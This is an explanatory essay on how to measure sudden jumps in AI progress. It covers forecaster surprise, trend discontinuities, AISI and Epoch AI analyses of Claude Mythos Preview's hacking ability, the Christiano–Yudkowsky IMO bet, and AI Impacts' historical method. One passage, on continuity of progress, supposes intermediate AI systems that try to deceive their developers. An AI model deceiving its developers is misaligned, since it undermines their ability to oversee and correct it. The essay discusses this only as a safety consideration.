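# Forecaster surprise as a measure of sudden jumps in AI progress

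## What a claim of a sudden jump in AI capability says

Forecaster surprise is the gap between what people predicted about artificial intelligence and what AI systems then did. When a system does something years before forecasters expected it, researchers, journalists and officials often treat the surprise as evidence that progress has jumped. Another common measure is how far a new system's result lies above the trend projected from past measurements of the same ability. A result far above that trend is called a discontinuity. The two measures often agree, but they can disagree because people overlook obvious trends and because people with inside knowledge sometimes expect a trend to break.

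In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it held back from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. The company wrote that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding and exploiting software flaws. Its evidence included a flaw that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and test scores well above those of its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But new models usually beat old ones, so a leap has to be more than the improvement one would have expected anyway. Anthropic did not give a figure for that expected improvement.

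### Metric, reference, date and threshold

Two months later the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), tried to check the claim. It had to fill in what Anthropic had left out, starting with the metric, the number used to track an ability over time.

Most AI metrics come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the index covers only part of what Anthropic claimed. For finding flaws in source code, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark on which scores could still rise much, so it used the public record of flaws at 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws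 was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and an equally large search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advance in finding them was unclear.

Calling a result an advance on expectations also requires a reference forecast to compare it with. This can be a person's prediction or a mechanical one, such as a trend extrapolation, which extends past data by a fixed rule. Epoch AI extended a straight line through its index since early 2025. The line would reach Mythos Preview's score about seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The choice of trend can change the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the writer Ramez Naam found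 that Mythos broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies, since Anthropic had only gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that analysis means anything.

Whether a result counts as a sudden jump also depends on the date of the trend it is compared with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking task, in working time for a human expert, at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the task length by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the faster rate by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. A model that quadrupled the length in a year would therefore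 be well ahead of the November trend but well behind the February one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Both models also did so well on AISI's longest tasks that the test could hardly measure how far ahead they were.

A claim of a sudden jump also needs a threshold for how far above the reference a result must lie to count as sudden. Seven months is a lot in a field where a measured ability doubles in under five. It is very little compared with the cases collected by AI Impacts, a research group that measures a jump by the years of earlier progress it contains. Several of those jumps exceed a century, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). There is no agreed cut-off, so descriptions vary. In *Our evaluation of Claude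 Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### Milestones and probability forecasts

Some claims of a jump concern a milestone that an AI system either has or has not reached, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. A milestone has no curve of its own to extend, so these claims are usually compared with a forecast, made on a known date, of the probability that the milestone would be reached by a certain time.

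Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk who had long disagreed about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive, made such forecasts about the IMO. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, which were 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano conceded that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, but he still thought people understood the field well enough to have "the right to be surprised" by a win.

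Forecasters can compare their forecasts with events only after a question resolves, meaning that it is settled by a rule fixed in advance. The exact rule mattered for the IMO question. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest, required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle, and he gave his 16% probability to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. When OpenAI announced a gold-medal-level result in July 2025, one commenter thought it did not yet meet the terms of the bet. A prediction market on the question, where people trade on the outcome, rose to 93% and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

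Anyone who measures surprise this way must also choose whose forecasts to use. Some studies ask AI researchers, and others ask superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, such as volunteers who finished in the top 2% in a year of the Good Judgment Project's contest on world politics.

### A break, a fast rate, a short time and a surprise

People who talk about sudden progress often conflate different things, including a break in a trend, a fast trend, and a short time until some event. Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete has doubled every eight months for years. If the next model multiplies it by ten, the trend has broken. If the length had instead been doubling every month all along, progress would be very fast, but another doubling would only continue the trend. Calendar time, the number of weeks or months before an event such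 as the arrival of a dangerous system, depends on the starting point as well as the slope, so a slow curve can reach a threshold before a steep one if it starts much closer.

An outcome that nobody expected can involve none of these. Surprise depends on what the observer expected as well as on the outcome, so the same event can surprise one observer and not another.

The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates speed from continuity. Fast progress can follow a predictable pattern, and slow progress can contain surprising breakthroughs. But *Takeoff*, the part of the book about how AI might transform society, then treats continuity as a matter of surprise. It describes speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, while "continuity can be thought of as a measure of 'surprise'". Many people assume the same without writing it down.

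The smoothness of a curve doesn't determine whether someone will be surprised by it, because surprise also depends on what that person knows. CeSIA explains that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 was not completely surprising "given the increase in scale". Someone who didn't know about the increase in scale could have been astonished by the same improvement.

Reporters similarly treated AISI's trend curve as a measure of expectations. AISI had fitted the curve to past models' test scores and warned that it was "not a future prediction". Help Net Security, in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, reported the results above the curve as progress "faster than expected". The Decoder, in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, went further and wrote "faster than anyone expected". The curve doesn't measure what anyone expected, and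 some people may well have expected faster progress than it showed.

People are also sometimes surprised when the evidence for a break is weak. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin conceded that Mythos might not be such a big jump over other models. If so, he argued, people had been "sleeping on AI and cyber", and Mythos made them notice something that was already becoming true. Similarly, the IMO gold surprised even many of OpenAI's own researchers, according to the company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve.

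People can also be surprised by a rate of progress. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called that level of AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". It came five months earlier than in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress already considered aggressive. The forecasters did not need to see a sudden jump in any single model's capability to revise their forecasts.

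Whether a curve shows a sudden jump depends on what is on its horizontal axis. Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data. They deliberately make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, capabilities might rise sharply within a short period, but so would research effort. Progress could then look like a sudden jump when plotted by date and still follow the old trend when plotted against effort.

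### Warning, correction and competition

These distinctions affect how much warning people get. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer who can foresee a capability can prepare for it, for example by improving the detection of misuse before models get better at hacking. They add that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that emergency efforts take too many resources to serve as a general strategy. Their approach can tolerate some sudden improvements, provided that a model does not go from completely incapable to reliable at a task in one step, that surprises stay rare, and that each affects only a narrow ability.

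But a visible jump can sometimes give better warning than steady progress, if it leaves enough time to act. With steady progress, people may get used to each change and never react. For some decisions, the jump hardly matters. Wiblin thinks the right response to AI hacking depends on what the models can do and where the trend is going, however large the gap is between one model and the next.

The chance to correct mistakes depends more directly on the shape of the curve. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a very steep curve. A steep curve still includes intermediate systems, such as ones that try to deceive their developers but are bad at it. Researchers can study these and get more than one attempt at making such systems safe, which a true step doesn't allow. *takes on takeoff* adds that safety methods that worked before a discontinuity may stop working after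 it, and that their earlier success may give a false sense of security.

One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* objected that an AI that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would be "continuous" but no safer for it. The essay's author replied that a developer with sensible oversight could still notice the rise and halt the training. That works only if someone is watching closely enough to react within hours and competition doesn't rule out a pause. Otherwise, the rise is in practice a sudden jump, and how long it takes matters as much as whether it is continuous.

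A jump can put one developer far ahead if it is large compared with the gap between competitors. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. A seven-month jump is at least as large as that gap. Mythos Preview's lead over its closest rival was smaller, because GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and was about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. A developer could also get far ahead without a jump, if progress is so fast that a few months of secrecy give it a large advantage.

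## How to measure surprise from a stated forecast

If someone stated a forecast, anyone can calculate how surprising the outcome was without asking how surprised people felt. Researchers do not agree on a single formula. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions used in research on the brain. A handful are enough for forecasts about AI, and the choice among them depends mostly on whether the forecaster gave a probability for an event, a range for a number or date, or beliefs about rival explanations.

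### Surprisal and tail probability

Surprisal applies to an event to which a forecaster gave a probability p:

surprisal = −log2(p)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event forecast at 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event at 25% has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another. The surprisals of independent events add up, so they can be totaled over many questions. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the simpler measure 1 − p always ranks events in the same order as surprisal, but it hardly separates very unlikely ones. Events at 1% and 0.01% score 0.99 and 0.9999, while their surprisals are 6.6 and 13.3 bits.

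Surprisal works badly for a forecast of a number, such as a benchmark score, because every exact value is improbable. Someone who expects a score of about 60% would give almost no probability to 61.37%. Analysts can instead use the tail probability, the forecast's probability of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. If a forecaster gave a 5% chance to a score of 80% or more, and the score is 80%, the tail probability is 5%.

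Statisticians convert a tail probability into bits with the same logarithm and call the result an S-value. *Surprise!* (Cole, Edwards and Greenland, 2020) recommends S-values because they show how little information conventional statistics supply. A tail probability of 5%, a common cut-off for a "significant" result, is only 4.3 bits, which is slightly more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin.

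*Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) distinguishes the S-value from the everyday feeling of surprise. An S-value describes how unexpected a result is inside a "small fictional world" where the chosen model is true. For a forecast, that is a world where the forecaster's probabilities are right. A high S-value is evidence against those probabilities, but it doesn't identify which of the forecaster's assumptions was wrong. A milestone that arrives very late can have as small a tail probability as one that arrives very early, so claims about jumps also depend on the direction of the surprise.

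### Years early and standardised error

When people forecast a date, the easiest measure to understand is the number of years by which the event came early:

years early = median forecast date − actual date

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. AI Impacts also measures jumps in years, but from an extrapolated trend instead of a person's median.

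This measure leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people both give 2035 as their median for a milestone that an AI system reaches in 2025. One had given a 10% chance of its happening by then, and the other 0.1%. Both were ten years out, but the event carries 3.3 bits for one and 10 bits for the other. Dividing the error by the spread of the forecast partly corrects for this:

standardised error = (outcome − median) / spread

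The spread can be the standard deviation or the distance between the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the forecast. If the forecast is bell-shaped, a result two standard deviations above the middle has a tail probability of 2.3%, or 5.5 bits of surprise.

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) provides a forecast for trying these measures. The 21 people who had answered the question on this forecasting website had a combined median of 1 December 2025, with quartiles at 27 June 2025 and 13 September 2026. Suppose an eligible model had won gold on 21 July 2025, which is 133 days, or 0.36 years, before the median. The quartiles are 443 days apart, so the error would have been 0.30 of the spread. If the forecasters' probability was spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, the tail probability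 would have been about 29%, or 1.8 bits, so the forecasters would have had little reason for surprise.

The forecast is also skewed towards later dates. The upper quartile is 286 days after the median, but the lower quartile is only 157 days before it, and the forecasters gave a 9.6% chance to a date after the start of 2030. An outcome a given number of days before the median is therefore much more surprising than one the same number of days after it. A tail probability reflects this difference, but a standardised error does not.

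### Bayesian surprise

Another approach is to measure how much an outcome changes someone's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing new data:

Bayesian surprise = sum over all hypotheses M of P(M|D) × log2[P(M|D) / P(M)]

Here P(M) is the observer's belief in a hypothesis before seeing the data D, and P(M|D) is the belief afterwards. If the data change no beliefs, the sum is zero. Itti and Baldi named the unit a "wow", which is the surprise from a doubling of belief in one hypothesis, before averaging. The formula weights hypotheses by P(M|D). Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, weighted them by P(M), which gives a somewhat different number, so anyone reporting Bayesian surprise needs to say which weighting they used.

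Baldi's example is the random static on an untuned television. Any exact pattern of dots is extremely improbable, so every frame has a very high surprisal. The viewer is surprised when the static begins, but after a few seconds expects more of it, and further frames don't change the viewer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi point out that a very improbable observation causes little surprise if it is equally improbable under two rival hypotheses, because it doesn't help to choose between them.

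"Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention" reports that when eight people watched video clips, 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that the Bayesian surprise formula rated as more surprising than average. This supports Bayesian surprise as a model of attention, but it doesn't show that the formula is the best way to score forecasts.

The distinction matters for AI results. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, separated results that might generate hype from results that would tell people something new. Bayesian surprise is a way to measure the second.

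Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a related measure, "Bayes Factor surprise", that comes closer to what people mean by a jump. It is the probability of a result if the underlying process has just changed, divided by its probability if the process has not. Suppose a benchmark score had a 5% chance if the old trend continued and a 20% chance if a faster one had begun. The ratio is 4, so an analyst who had thought a change 10% likely should now think it about 31% likely. If the score had a 5% chance either way, its surprisal under the old trend would be the same, but the ratio would be 1 and the score would be no evidence of a change.

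### Weaver's distinction between improbable and surprising

There are 635,013,559,600 possible bridge hands, according to Pavlicek, in *Hand Evaluation Stats*. Any particular hand therefore carries 39.2 bits of surprisal, and yet players pick up such hands all evening without astonishment. In 1948 the American mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a way to separate improbable events from surprising ones. In the account by Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, an event is surprising only if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives Weaver's formula:

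surprise index of outcome i = (p1² + p2² + … + pn²) / pi

The numerator is the expected probability of the outcome that occurs. When all outcomes are equally likely, as with bridge hands, the index is 1 regardless of how many there are. Values well above 1 indicate surprise.

Suppose a forecaster divides next year's best score on a benchmark into four bands. The squares of the probabilities add up to 0.36, which gives these values:

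| Best score | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0.10 | 3.32 | 3.60 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.20 |
| Above 80% | 0.10 | 3.32 | 3.60 |

Suppose another forecaster has no idea what to expect and gives 10% to each of ten bands. A score in the top band again gives 3.32 bits of surprise, but its index is only 1, because the forecaster gave every band the same 10% chance.

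The same comparison works in bits. The expected surprisal is the average of the surprisals, weighted by their probabilities. For the four bands it is 1.69 bits, so a score above 80% is 1.64 bits more surprising than the forecaster should have expected. For the ten equal bands, the expected surprisal is 3.32 bits and the excess is zero.

Both calculations depend on how someone divides the outcomes. Hoffmann, in *On Probability & Life's Little Miracles*, recalls a game of whist in Bucklesham, Suffolk, reported in January 1998, in which each of the four hands contained a complete suit. That deal was as probable as any other exact deal, but it startles people because they compare "perfect deals" with everything else. *A structural model of intuitive probability* (2011) attributes such reactions to unexpected simplicity, as when children get excited about a car's mileage reaching 33333. Under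 the model, that reading has a subjective probability of 1 in 10,000, which is also the share of five-digit numbers with all digits the same.

After an AI result, people can usually find some category in which it looks remarkable. Using such a category is fine if someone chose it beforehand. A forecasting question with a resolution rule fixes the category before anyone knows the outcome, so people can't choose it to fit the result.

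### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 illustrates these measures. A gold medal had a surprisal of 3.64 bits at Christiano's probability of 8%, and 2.64 bits at 16%, the figure Christiano eventually used for Yudkowsky's estimate. The difference is one bit because one probability is twice the other. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned log2(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

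The payoffs are unequal because the probabilities are low. Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, by his own estimate, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits by his. Neither could expect the bet to provide much evidence about which of them was the better forecaster.

Christiano originally added that someone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a win, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky after a failure. This follows from Bayes' rule if one of the two has the right probabilities and the observer has no other evidence. One commenter called the 2:1 change far too strong, since neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano defended the calculation as a natural way to assign weights, but agreed that it was unreasonable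 as a recommendation and moved it to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. The commenter's objection seems correct, because the bit measures who did better on this question, and how far that should affect trust on other questions is a separate judgement.

Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his wider views. His probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt transition to very powerful AI, might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to 40%. Itti and Baldi's formula gives about 0.13 and 0.08 bits of surprise for these changes, far less than the 3.64 bits for the medal itself.

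Together with his 8%, the takeoff figures imply that he gave an AI gold medal about a 13% chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and about a 6% chance otherwise. The medal would have been surprising in either world, so it could only partly distinguish between them.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for gold. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's result, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad* (2025). The bet required an AI built before the contest that could win gold under the IMO Grand Challenge's time controls. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that Google's system worked within the 4.5-hour limit. Yudkowsky's forecast had left out the Grand Challenge's open-source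 rule, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

The victory was narrower than the single bit suggests. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did. He had also said in advance that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems. By his own rule, the result did not justify the full move to 50%.

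Christiano had worried that gold was a noisy target, because AI would get four attempts and one of the contests might happen to be easy for machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder competition, made the same point with the 2015 problems. He thought a specialised program could have scored 35 points on them while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6. Ten years later, language models also scored 35 without solving problem 6. They were much more general than the program he had in mind, but part of any surprise about a medal still depends on which problems were chosen.

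### Calibration and selection

Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, one in ten happens. When one does, that event alone doesn't show whether 10% was too low. The same is true of Christiano's 8%, since events given that probability should happen about once in every twelve or thirteen forecasts.

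With enough questions, at least one surprise is almost certain. Someone who makes 20 independent forecasts of 10% has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. The statistician David Hand calls this the law of truly large numbers in *Why coincidences miracles and rare events happen every day*, an interview by Navin (2014). He says that with enough opportunities, someone, somewhere, is overwhelmingly likely to see an incredibly rare event. AI forecasters have made predictions about many benchmarks and milestones, and people remember the startling results.

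Counting only the milestones that happened can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters look as if they badly underestimated AI. Suppose such forecasters give 10% to each of 100 independent AI milestones. About ten will happen. Those ten have a combined surprisal of 33 bits, equivalent to odds of one in ten billion. The 90 that do not happen add 0.15 bits each, or 14 bits in all. The total is 47 bits, exactly what the forecasters should have expected.

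Selection can also happen without anyone picking cases. A researcher who compares the date of every milestone reached so far with its median forecast leaves out the milestones that are late and still unreached. Any milestone with a median forecast in the 2030s that was reached by 2026 was reached early. Such a sample will show AI ahead of expectations even if forecasters, on the whole, expect milestones too soon.

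### Testing a set of forecasts

A proper test fixes its questions and resolution rules before the outcomes are known and counts every question whose deadline has passed. For yes-or-no questions, the analyst adds up the surprisal of each outcome, including the small amounts for events that did not occur. The average per question is the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. Nelson (2016) shows that this score is equivalent to the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. An average of 1 bit corresponds to a geometric mean of 50%.

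The score means little until the analyst compares it with the score the forecasters should have expected. Williamson and colleagues used a similar comparison for statistical models of students' abilities. They generated data from each model, resampled them 1,000 times to find the range in which 95% of the scores fell, and checked whether the score on the observed data lay outside it. An analyst of AI forecasts can likewise simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities. If forecasters give each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, between 5 and 16 happen in about 95% of simulations, for a total surprisal of 31 to 66 bits. If 20 happened, the total would be 79 bits, and the analyst could reject the stated probabilities with some confidence.

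Forecasters who are overconfident in both directions get high totals, so a high total doesn't by itself show that AI went faster than forecasters expected. The analyst needs to check whether the errors mostly point towards faster progress. When the forecasts are of dates, half of all milestones should arrive before the median. The chance of 15 or more out of 20 doing so would be about 2%, provided that the sample included the milestones not yet reached. The same people's forecasts on other subjects also help. If elections and wars surprise them just as often, their surprise at AI may reflect how they forecast in general.

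These calculations treat the questions as independent, but AI questions rarely are. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science at once, so twenty early milestones may all reflect a single surprise. To allow for this, the analyst has to simulate related questions together, which widens the range of results that chance can explain. Asking forecasters in advance how likely the milestones are to arrive together would make the simulation rely much less on guesswork.

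## How to measure a jump against the past trend

Most technologies have no dated forecasts that an analyst could score, so AI Impacts compares each advance with the technology's own past progress. It has done this for ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and many other technologies to learn whether AI is likely to progress in sudden jumps.

### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The analyst chooses a metric and collects its values over time. For each new value, the analyst decides what shape the trend had up to then, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and when that trend began. The past rate is the average progress per year from the start of the trend to the last value before the new one. The rest is arithmetic and gives the size of the jump in years:

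size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since last value

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed years excludes progress that only makes up for lost time, so if a metric stands still for a century and then rises by a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

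A discontinuity is moderate if 10 to 100 years of progress arrive at once, and large if at least 100 years do. But even a large one may mean little when the earlier data are sparse or erratic, because almost any new value would miss the trend line. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new value clearly departs from an established trend.

There is no formula for judging whether a jump is robust, but a more ambiguous trend requires a bigger jump. Argon flashes, a very bright light source, appeared in 1943, about 1,000 years earlier than the past trend predicted, but the researchers did not consider the jump robust. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt did qualify, even though the data contained only three earlier heights, because it came about 8,500 years early. The pyramid at Meidum, built some 40 years later, was over 1,000 years early but did not qualify,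 because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

### Ten large and robust jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It reports 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, only 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

One event can cause jumps in several metrics, and it is easy to invent more metrics that are nearly the same, so AI Impacts also counts events. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one metric. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, intercontinental missiles, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, a new type of superconductor, and the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

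Most of the 88 jumps were in features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Someone can set a record for size by deciding to build something enormous, even if it isn't very useful.

The two AI trends had no ten-year jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose very regularly. The most notable exception was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced both faster computers and a strong new program, Rybka 3. Other rating lists also jumped then without changing their hardware, so the faster computers explain only part of the jump.

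The other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network entered in the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump equals 3 years of progress at the previous rate if progress is measured by the error rate, 4 if by its logarithm and 6 if by its reciprocal. AI Impacts finds the logarithm and reciprocal more plausible, because reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% should be harder than reducing one from 50% to 49%.

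This is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth. The earlier trend covered only two contests, and measured by raw error rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of that trend.

Ten years is also a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on how often technologies jump, imagined a secret AI project that spent $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power was then growing so fast that this 10,000-fold increase would have come slightly less than four years early. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, ten years of progress would multiply it by about 50 million. A much smaller jump could still leave defenders no time to prepare.

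### Base rates

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so this figure is not the chance that a typical technology has one. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and online questions, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, then pursued the cases for which it could find data.

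AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even this bound is uncertain, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The trends also overlap, with four of the ten events coming from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

The investigation shows that large jumps happen in quite different technologies and can matter even though they are rare. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, but these accounted for 14% of its total progress.

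Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample. He assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

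Sempere's sample is better, but his measurements are weaker because he relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgement. He also suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that some of the 50 entries, such as robotics, are whole fields. A field can easily contain one jump while most of its technologies progress smoothly, so the rate for a single technology could be substantially lower than Sempere's figure.

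### The forecast inside the method

This method uses only past data, but it still requires a forecast. The analyst has to assume that the past rate will continue and choose which curve to extend.

Suppose a metric has the values 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years, and then reaches 400 the next year. If the analyst assumes a linear trend, the past rate is 70 units in three years, or 23.3 a year. The new gain of 320 units equals 13.7 years of progress at that rate, but it took one year, so the discontinuity is 12.7 years. If the analyst assumes exponential growth, the past rate is one doubling a year. The rise from 80 to 400 is log2(5), or 2.3 doublings, which equals 2.3 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 1.3 years. The jump therefore counts as a moderate discontinuity under the linear assumption but falls far below the threshold under the exponential one.

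It is often unclear which curve best fits real data. Ten of AI Impacts' trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of the ten may have progressed more erratically, but a badly chosen curve can also create an apparent jump.

The choice matters a lot for the SS Great Eastern, a giant iron passenger ship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record of ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships. Three years before the Great Eastern, the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships, so the overall trend can't have been much steeper than the naval one.

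The record for the warships, in an old measure of cargo capacity, rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. An exponential curve through those two values grows about 0.43% a year. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, a size it reached 416 years earlier than that curve would. Measured against a straight line through the same values, it was nearly 1,800 years early.

But the growth of warships had been speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it well:

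tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants that the analyst fits to the data. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls along a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about 11 years early, however big it was, and the Great Eastern was 11 years early. By displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside, it was 407 years early on the exponential trend and 13 years early on the hyperbolic one. The hyperbola also removes all eleven ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found in the tonnage of the warships.

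Other ships took 41 years to exceed the Great Eastern's length and 43 to exceed its gross tonnage, so the exponential forecast was much too slow and the hyperbolic one too fast. The ship was a financial failure, and AI Impacts thinks poor business sense may partly explain its size.

Analysts of AI face the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that several upward-bending curves fit each of its main capability metrics well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

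### The choices left to judgement

AI Impacts is open about how much its researchers had to decide for themselves. These are the main choices, with the group's reasons:

| Choice | Usual rule | AI Impacts' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Choose metrics that matter to someone, have data and might contain a jump | The aim was to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they arise; good data are too scarce for a representative sample |
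| Values to test | Require at least two earlier values, and leave out cases where earlier data are probably missing | Without a known trend, an apparent jump is uninformative |
| Shape of the trend | Assume a line or an exponential unless the data clearly show something else; lean towards an exponential if in doubt | Exponential curves are much more common in technology than curves such as hyperbolas |
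| Start of the trend | Recognise a faster growth mode only at its third point | One fast result is not enough to change the best guess about future progress |
| Past rate | Average the progress between the first and last values instead of fitting a line | The researcher has already picked a period with a steady trend, so the average is a reasonable proxy |
| Robustness | Let a researcher judge whether the new value clearly leaves the trend | When the past trend is unclear, missing it is unsurprising |

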